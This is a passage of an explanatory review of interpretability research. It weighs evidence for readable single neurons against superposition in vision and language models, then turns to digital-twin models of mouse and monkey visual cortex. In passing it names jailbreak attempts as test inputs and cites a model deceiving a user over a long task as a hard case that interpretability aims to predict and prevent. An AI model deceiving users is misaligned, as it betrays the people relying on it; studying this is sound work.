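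The explanation that the unit detects a V shape common to cat faces and cars contradicts *Zoom In*, which had ruled out a shared property. An experimenter can test it the same way as a curve detector. If it is right, drawn V shapes should activate the unit even without fur or metal, and cat faces and cars should activate it less when the V is covered or distorted. The explanation would also have to account for the unit's response to cat legs.

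The second example is a circuit that Olah and Cammarata found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread over a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of these neurons, from which later neurons could recover it, as the readouts do in the example with two units. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads this combination, which would mean that it doesn't store anything for the network. They published no other circuit of this kind, and Cammarata knows of none, so if the new analysis is right, the field has lost its main example of superposition in a real circuit.

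The third argument comes from retraining. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. This time, 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Superposition results from a lack of room, so it does not explain the difference between two networks of the same size.

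The last layer may be an easy case, however, because InceptionV1 has 1,024 units there for 1,000 classes, or about one per class. The versions that Cammarata trained over a 300-fold range of sizes are more important. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts. For example, one neuron in a small network responded to many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds. If networks combine unrelated things in one neuron when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should instead have had the most polysemantic neurons.

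These results are hard to reconcile with the survey of 835 vision models by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in which the original InceptionV1 scored highest and more accurate models tended to score lower. But the survey averaged over whole networks, whereas Cammarata's figures of 99 to 100 percent are for one layer. The survey's score may also be too low for neurons that represent abstract concepts. People who know nothing about the retrained network could settle part of the disagreement by taking the two-choice test on its units.

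### What counts as one main job

For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary figures from audits of Qwen3-32B, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation as separate "poles". Roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Results were similar for models with up to trillions of parameters.

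Counting poles makes neurons look cleaner than counting whole neurons would. A neuron that responds positively to one thing and negatively to something unrelated has two clean poles, but earlier studies might have called it polysemantic. If 90 percent of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both poles are clean in 81 percent of neurons. Counting poles separately is reasonable for gated neurons, since the two signs push the model in opposite directions. But a percentage of poles isn't comparable with the 1.7 percent of neurons that OpenAI's project found interpretable in GPT-2 XL, and the models, tools and standards differ too.

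The treatment of weak activations matters even more. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that responds more weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines and other technology of the period. Suppose that a researcher collects all the passages above some cutoff and counts a topic as a job if it makes up at least 10 percent of them. With invented figures, the result could be:

| Cutoff, as a share of the strongest activation | *Titanic* | Other voyages | Technology of the period | Jobs |
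|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97% | 3% | 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 82% | 15% | 3% | 2 |
| 20% | 55% | 28% | 17% | 3 |

The same neuron can have one, two or three jobs, depending on the activation cutoff. If the researcher treats all voyages as a single topic, those counts become one, one and two. A cutoff set by percentile also selects activations of different strengths in different neurons. The top 3 percent may all be strong in a neuron that responds often, but nearly all of them will be close to zero in a neuron that responds to one token in ten thousand.

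Cammarata acknowledges all this and regards the 90 percent as a rough indication. In the smaller samples Cammarata examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97 percent of the mixtures were not arbitrary. That is a weaker claim than saying a neuron has one main job. A neuron that responds to voyages and steam engines has two jobs, but they are related. For the dispute over superposition, the most important question is whether the things that share a neuron are related.

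Cammarata attributes the neurons that still look polysemantic to recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already responds to, then to things related to those. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". Each step follows from the one before, but the last phrase doesn't contain the letters "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training could easily take "iy" and "do it yourself" for an arbitrary pair.

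Under superposition, a neuron's new uses would have no reason to resemble its existing ones, because a network with too few neurons for its features could combine unrelated features in many almost equally good ways. Cammarata followed the least readable neurons in a new copy of InceptionV1 with the original architecture, and reports that their new uses were similar to their existing ones.

With enough intermediate steps, people could probably connect almost any two concepts, so a neuron in a fully trained model is weak evidence for recursive generalization. Snapshots from training are much better evidence, because they can show whether the neuron responded to "diy" before it responded to "do it yourself". Another check would be to mix real pairs of a neuron's uses with random pairs and ask judges who don't know which are which to rate how closely each pair is related.

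### Judging a neuron by what it adds

Shone and Dunlap identify three observations that had turned researchers away from studying single neurons: a neuron responds to many unrelated inputs, the representation of a concept seems to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They re-examine all three by looking at what a neuron adds to the residual stream.

Because a neuron's output vector is fixed, a neuron with many unrelated inputs could still have a simple function if adding that vector is useful in all those cases. An example is the Llama neuron that adds "John" for both a password tool and a Gospel. Its gate opens only when its activation is negative, so the model adds the reverse of its output vector.

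Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the J-lens to interpret output vectors. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure refers to cases in which a neuron is active, and it does not measure how varied the neuron's inputs are.

The "John" neuron also shows a difficulty with this approach. It is in layer 28 of 32, where neurons can directly affect the choice of the next word. Two people named John may have nothing else in common, so a researcher still has to understand the neuron's inputs to predict when it will respond.

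Shone and Dunlap's second finding is that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which they tested by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. This makes it easier to follow a concept through a model, because researchers don't need to work out a new way to interpret the outputs at every layer.

The third finding is that many neurons usually have to change before a model gets a fact wrong, which supports the old view that facts are spread out. But these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a distributed representation can still be readable one neuron at a time. This differs from the superposition in the example with two units, where a single activation shows little about which feature is present. However, the finding doesn't show that someone who read all the neurons could work out how the model combines them.

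### Replies to the case for neurons

Cammarata's essay is informal and presented as a working hypothesis, but it attracted far more attention than most technical papers. Some replies in the MIT Technology Review article that *Media Monitor* summarises were sharply critical. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture of interpretability much.

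These objections are mostly about what researchers would gain from readable neurons. Even if 90 percent of a model's neurons each have one main function, researchers may understand very little of how the neurons work together, just as a dictionary doesn't explain the plot of a novel. Cammarata agrees that it's an open question how much combinations of neurons matter, and that some readers have taken the claims too far.

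The number of neurons involved indicates the size of the problem. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a model must keep at each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent, the increase that Tigges and colleagues had accepted. The measurements covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters.

| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
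| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

As models grow, the share of neurons needed falls, but the number rises in every family. A person reading one short description per second would need 79 hours to read about the neurons behind a single token in the largest Gemma model. If Bushnaq is right, the true number is higher still, because the same rise in loss corresponds to more missing structure in a larger model.

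The 286,000 neurons are spread over 62 layers, or about 4,600 per layer, while one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet had fewer than 300 active learned features. The comparison is only approximate because the models differ and the features left up to 35 percent of the variance in that layer unexplained. Still, researchers had hoped that sparse autoencoders would provide this kind of shorter description.

A small number of neurons may be enough for a particular task. According to inneratom-ai, researchers at Transluce, an AI research nonprofit, showed in November 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be sparse and faithful to the model. In one test, about a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. Subject-verb agreement is simple and well understood, unlike most behaviour that worries safety researchers.

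Part of the apparent cleanness may also come from the model's design. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router decides which tokens each expert receives, so an expert's neurons receive text that has already been sorted. In two such models, inneratom-ai ignored the router and grouped the same tokens with K-means. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, which suggests that much of their selectivity comes from the sorting. The test did not include the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is. Sorting also could not explain the figures for Qwen3-32B, which has no separate experts.

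### What each side would have to show

Scores alone are unlikely to settle the dispute, because both neurons and learned features can score well on ordinary text. testingthewaters proposes trying descriptions on much harder inputs, such as patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, strings of random words, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, system prompts, and attempts to get around a model's safety training. A description would have to tell researchers more about what the model will do than they could learn by reading the prompt.

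Supporters of neurons would also need other people to do the counting. Those people would have to judge a random sample of neurons, with the cutoff and the definition of a job fixed in advance, and judge random directions and the neurons of an untrained model in the same way. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90 percent claim. Tigges and colleagues name results that would have counted against them, such as finding that the units with identifiable roles were groups of neurons rather than single ones. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

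Training the same network several times from different random initial weights would help distinguish the two explanations. If networks combine unrelated features because they lack room, which features share a neuron should be largely random and change from one run to the next. If neurons grow by recursive generalization, the combinations may also vary, but they should consist of related things every time.

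Supporters of superposition would need to find a circuit in a trained network where unrelated features share neurons and a later neuron recovers one of those features from the combination. Cammarata says this evidence is missing. They could test such a circuit by changing the combination and checking that the later neuron responds as predicted. To justify training a second network, they would also have to show that its features explain or predict something about the original model that the model's own neurons do not, and that the same features don't appear when the model's weights are random.

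The hardest test for both is to explain a complex behaviour that nobody planted in the model, such as deceiving a user over a long task, well enough to predict when it will happen and to prevent it.

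## Using the same method on computer models of real brains

Neuroscientists have brought the method back to the study of the brain by applying it to digital twins, which are networks trained to predict how particular recorded biological neurons respond to new stimuli. Researchers can show a digital twin millions of images, far more than they could show an animal.

Researchers can check a description of a unit in InceptionV1 by running InceptionV1, because that is the network they want to explain. A description based on a digital twin of a brain can be wrong either because it doesn't fit the twin or because the twin doesn't respond as the animal would.

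### From the animal to the model and back

The work starts with an animal that looks at natural images or films while researchers record from its biological neurons, often thousands at once. They then train a network to predict the recordings. The network has a core that all the neurons share and a small readout for each neuron. In simplified form, the predicted response of neuron *i* to a stimulus *s* is

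*r̂*ᵢ(*s*) = *f*(*w*ᵢ · *c*(*s*, *p*ᵢ) + *b*ᵢ),

where *c*(*s*, *p*ᵢ) is the list of features that the core computes at position *p*ᵢ in the image. The position is the centre of the neuron's receptive field. Training finds *p*ᵢ, the weights *w*ᵢ and the constant *b*ᵢ for each neuron.

Sharing the core makes up for short recordings. One neuron's responses to 5,000 images are very little data for training a deep network. If 2,000 neurons respond to the same images, all ten million responses help train the core.

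A common choice for the quantity that training minimizes is

*r̂* − *r* log *r̂*,

where *r* is the recorded response. It is lowest when the prediction equals the response. It also penalizes an error of a given size less when the response is strong, which suits biological neurons because their strong responses vary more from one presentation to the next.

Researchers then test the digital twin on stimuli they left out of training and measure how well its predictions correlate with the recorded responses. A neuron's response varies even when the same stimulus is repeated, so even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1. Researchers therefore often divide the twin's correlation by an estimate of the highest possible one. If the twin reaches 0.39 and a perfect model would reach 0.60, the normalized correlation is 0.65.

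Researchers can run large experiments on a twin that passes this test. Because the twin has gradients, they can also optimize stimuli on it without the slow search that Tsai and Cox proposed for biological neurons. Finally, they return to the animal and present the stimuli they selected using the twin.

### Images made for individual mouse neurons

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, carried out all these steps in five mice. On the first day, they showed each mouse 5,000 photographs once and another 100 ten times each, for half a second at a time. A microscope recorded the activity of more than 2,000 neurons per mouse in the primary visual cortex, or V1. Overnight, they trained a network with three convolutional layers in its core and used activation maximization to generate an image for each of 150 neurons.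 On later days, they used three-dimensional pictures of the tissue to find the same neurons again, and showed the mouse the generated images.

According to the standard description, a V1 neuron responds best to a Gabor pattern, a few parallel stripes that fade out towards the edges. Many of the generated images instead contained sharp corners, checkerboards or curved strokes. Walker and colleagues compared the generated images with four other kinds, including the neuron's linear receptive field, which is the best stimulus predicted by a version of the network without nonlinear steps.

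| Generated image compared with | Neurons tested | Stronger response to the generated image | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear receptive field | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor pattern | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best patch of a photograph | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The whole of that photograph | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The photographs came from a new set of 5,000, so a larger collection might contain patches that activate the neurons more strongly. The best patches already looked strikingly like the generated images. The last three comparisons come from a single mouse. The researchers also chose neurons that responded reliably and whose responses the network predicted reasonably well, so the results don't cover neurons it predicted badly.

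The generated images had to be tested in the mice because activation maximization finds any image that raises the network's output, including images for which the network wrongly predicts a strong neural response. This problem doesn't arise when the network itself is the subject, because its output is the response being studied. In the mice, the predicted and recorded responses to the generated images had an average correlation of 0.68.

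### One core for many mice

A mouse's attention and the stability of the equipment limit how long a recording session can last. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) therefore pooled more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas. The videos the mice watched included action films such as *Mad Max* because movement strongly activates a mouse's visual system, as Bai (2025) explains in *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research*. The network also received each mouse's eye position, pupil size and running speed, all of which affect the neurons' responses.

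Wang and colleagues then froze the core and fitted only the other parts of the network to four new mice. With less than 30 minutes of video from each mouse, the median normalized correlation passed 0.65, while networks trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour to reach that level. The twins also predicted responses to kinds of stimuli absent from all the training data, such as flashing dots and moving noise. For drifting Gabor patterns, 16 minutes of video were enough for a median above 0.55, while networks trained on a single mouse needed more than an hour.

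To see whether a twin also reproduces tuning curves, Wang and colleagues presented moving noise with different orientations to three new mice and to their twins. They measured about 30,000 neurons in both the mice and the twins. For the 11 percent of neurons with an orientation selectivity index above 0.5 in the twin, the preferred orientation typically differed by 4 degrees between twin and animal. For the 43 percent with an index above 0.3, the typical difference was 7 degrees. Two random orientations would typically differ by 45 degrees.

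Researchers can therefore use the twin instead of the mouse to find the preferred orientation of a clearly tuned neuron, but more than half of the neurons were not clearly tuned by this standard. The twin and the mouse also agreed closely on preferred position, differing by about 2 degrees of the visual field, but only for strongly tuned neurons. Most neurons showed no strong preference for where the dots appeared.

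Researchers can also test a twin with new images after the animal has died. In the MICrONS project, researchers recorded from more than 70,000 neurons in one mouse, then cut that piece of the brain into thin slices and mapped its connections with an electron microscope. Wang and colleagues built a twin from the recordings and used each neuron's 512 readout weights to predict which of 11 anatomical types it belonged to. The predictions had a balanced accuracy of 32 percent, compared with 9 percent for guessing. The weights improved the predictions even when the classifier already knew the neuron's depth in the cortex, which is also a clue to its type.

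*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) used stimuli generated from a model and tested in live mice to study which changes to an image leave a V1 neuron's response unchanged. It then applied this analysis to the MICrONS data and found that neurons tend to tolerate more change than the neurons that send them input.

### Describing monkey neurons in words

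Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, built digital twins (computer models) of neurons in V1 and V4 of macaque monkeys. In each session, the animals saw between 7,500 and 15,000 different photographs, in 2.1-second trials of 15 images each. The researchers then showed the twins 1.2 million photographs. To see that many at the same pace, a monkey would have had to keep its eyes still for 47 hours.

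The large search revealed what suppresses a neuron as well as what excites it. Many of the neurons fire steadily even when the screen is grey. One visual feature raises this activity and a different feature lowers it, much as a gated neuron in a language model can respond in two directions. Karantzas and colleagues checked this against the animals' recorded responses to the test photographs that the twin predicted would produce the weakest response. For neurons with a high baseline, the recorded response was usually below the baseline. For neurons that are nearly silent at baseline, the prediction was no better than a random choice, because their activity can hardly fall further.

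*Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) used twins of this kind to describe 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4. The procedure resembles the explain-and-score loop for language models. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote detailed captions of the 15 photographs that most excited each neuron and, if the neuron's baseline was high enough, of the 15 that most suppressed it. It then used only the captions to write a short description of what the photographs had in common, such as a glossy, eye-like shape. An image generator drew new pictures from the description, and a program shifted, scaled and rotated each picture to get the most extreme response from the twin.

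The table gives the share of neurons whose best picture produced a response as extreme as the strongest or weakest few percent of responses to photographs. The last column shows the result when the program shifted, scaled and rotated random photographs instead.

| Area and kind of description | Required response | Pictures from the description | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, exciting | Top 5% | 96.1% | 8.8% |
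| V4, exciting | Top 1% | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, suppressing | Bottom 5% | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, exciting | Top 5% | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, exciting | Top 1% | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1, suppressing | Bottom 5% | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The descriptions for V1 were mostly about the orientation, fineness and contrast of edges, which physiologists already knew to be important there. This makes the V4 descriptions more credible, since the same procedure produced them. Lad and colleagues suggest that descriptions of what suppresses a neuron did worse in V1 because many different patterns may suppress a V1 neuron, or because words are too coarse for such simple features.

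The test is easier to pass than it looks from the percentages. The description summarises the top 15 photographs, but the top 1 percent of 1.2 million photographs is 12,000. A description that is too narrow can also pass, as it can for units of an artificial network. The twins predicted only 52 percent of the recorded V4 neurons well enough for the study, so the 96.1 percent amounts to about half of all the V4 neurons recorded.

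The main limitation is that Lad and colleagues tested the pictures only on the twins, not on the monkeys. The V4 twins, the photographs, and the language and image models all depend on similar collections of images, so they may agree with one another more than with the brain. The comparison with random photographs shows that the descriptions contain information about particular neurons in the twin, but only recordings from the animals can show whether the real neurons respond the same way.

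### Shape, texture and solid objects in V4

Physiologists had found that some V4 neurons respond more to outlines and others more to textures. In separate experiments, they had found that some prefer solid-looking shapes and others prefer flat ones. Nobody knew how the two preferences were related, because testing both in the same neurons takes more stimuli than a recording session allows. *Integrative Characterization of the Topography of V4 Neural Codes* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested both on an existing twin of macaque V4, which predicts the activity of 3,048 small patches of cortex, each containing about 100 neurons.

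They presented outlines, textures and about 30,000 computer-drawn solid shapes, along with flat versions that had the same outline. For each patch, they calculated

(*R*_solid − *R*_flat) / max(*R*_solid, *R*_flat),

where each *R* is the strongest response to that kind of stimulus. The index is positive if the patch prefers solid shapes. Patches that preferred texture tended to prefer flat shapes, and patches that preferred outlines tended to prefer solid ones. The correlation between texture preference and the solidity index was −0.59 on average when shading made the shapes look solid, and −0.65 when the shapes also had realistic textures.

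Many individual patches were less consistent. The index changed sign for 787 patches, about a quarter, when Bian and colleagues switched from shading to textured surfaces. One patch that seemed to prefer flat shapes hardly responded to any of the shaded stimuli and responded several times as strongly to photographs. AlexNet's deeper units had responded to white silhouettes in much the same way.

The twin was more sensitive to variation in texture than in shape, while the earlier study of single neurons had found the opposite. Averaging over 100 neurons could explain this, but so could prediction errors, because the twin had learned from photographs and not from drawn shapes. The link between outlines and solid shapes is therefore a prediction for physiologists to test.

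### Stories for particular parts of the brain

Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, tested their explanations on the same people whose brains they had modelled. Three people listened to stories for 20 hours in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons. The researchers ran the same stories through language models and trained a linear probe for each voxel, fitting a weighted sum of the models' activations to the voxel's response instead of to labels.

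To explain a voxel, the researchers searched for the phrases of one to three words that were predicted to produce the strongest responses, and had a language model summarise them, for example as "food preparation". A language model then wrote stories in which each paragraph matched the explanation for a different voxel. The three people returned to the scanner and read the stories. Of 51 voxels, 41 responded more to the paragraph written for them than to the others. The average increase was 0.2 standard deviations, while the researchers estimated that the largest achievable increase was typically 0.4 to 0.7. The explanations therefore captured some, but far from all, of what drives these voxels.

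Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* reports that the method separated three regions that all respond to places. The study itself supports this for two of them. Text about location names activated the retrosplenial cortex more than the other regions, and text about unappetizing foods did the same for the parahippocampal place area, but the text written for the occipital place area activated all three. The parahippocampal area's own best explanation was "scenes and settings", so "unappetizing foods" describes how it differs from the other two regions rather than what it mainly responds to.

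Antonello and colleagues also searched the prefrontal cortex for small regions that nobody had described before. They found candidates for dialogue, clock times and measurements, some of them in similar places in two people. In one person, 47 of 73 candidate regions responded significantly to their stories, but in the other only 21 of 128 did.

The researchers could attribute the failures mostly to the models of the voxels, because the stories matched the explanations and raised the responses that the models predicted. A voxel was more likely to respond as intended if two models of it, built on different language models, ranked phrases in a similar order. Researchers can easily make this comparison before they book time in a scanner.

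### Stimuli unlike the training data

A twin is useful largely for predicting the results of experiments that nobody has done on the animal, but these predictions may be its least reliable. Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, tested this with V4 recordings from three macaques. The animals had seen abstract patterns generated by an optimizer and pictures of objects on natural backgrounds. The models used features from networks trained on images, with weights for each recording site fitted by regression on the object pictures.

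On new object pictures, a model based on ResNet-50 reached a correlation above 0.6 for 85 percent of the sites, and no site fell below 0.4. On the generated patterns, only 38 percent of the sites were above 0.6, and 40 percent were below 0.4. Fitting the weights to the generated patterns improved the predictions for those patterns, but the model could then predict almost nothing about responses to object pictures. The network's features could thus account for either set of responses, but neither set of images was enough to find weights that worked for both.

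Natural images also revealed little about which features a neuron depends on. For many sites, the first layer of the network predicted responses to object pictures almost as well as the best layer. The layers differed clearly only on the generated patterns, where later layers often predicted responses better.

Ren and Bashivan compared 38 networks and found that those trained to resist adversarial examples often did better on the generated patterns. Being good at recognising objects in unusual images did not predict success. Lad and colleagues used V4 twins whose core was trained to resist adversarial examples. The mouse twins of Wang and colleagues performed well on several new kinds of stimuli, so a large drop is not inevitable, although the species, training and stimuli were all different.

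### Similar predictions from different computations

A twin can also predict well and still compute its predictions differently from the brain. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (Lima, Beyeler and colleagues, 2026) trained twins with eight designs on the same recordings from three freely moving mice, and examined each twin's hidden units with linear probes and tuning curves.

Two of the twins predicted the mouse neurons almost equally well, with average correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. Probes also detected a faint striped target equally well on both. But when telling eight orientations apart, the probes were right 78 percent of the time on one twin and 61 percent on the other. A researcher studying the hidden units to learn how V1 represents orientation would therefore reach different conclusions depending on the twin, and couldn't use the prediction scores to choose between them.

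Still, across the eight designs, twins that predicted better also tended to have more readable information about orientation in their internal representations, with a correlation of 0.79. But eight similar designs are a small sample, and Lima and colleagues describe the relation only as a trend within this family of models. Many of the hidden units had orientation tuning in the range reported for mice, but the researchers do not treat any hidden unit as the counterpart of a biological neuron.

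An intervention on a twin, such as silencing a hidden unit, therefore shows only how the twin arrives at its predictions, and the mouse may produce the same responses in a different way. To choose between two twins, researchers can search for stimuli on which their predictions disagree and present those to the animal. This test can rule out a twin whose predictions are wrong, but it can't detect that a twin with correct predictions computes them differently from the mouse. If researchers were studying a network for its own sake, they could look in its weights for how it produces its outputs. To learn how the mouse produces its responses, they would need to measure or manipulate the biological circuit.
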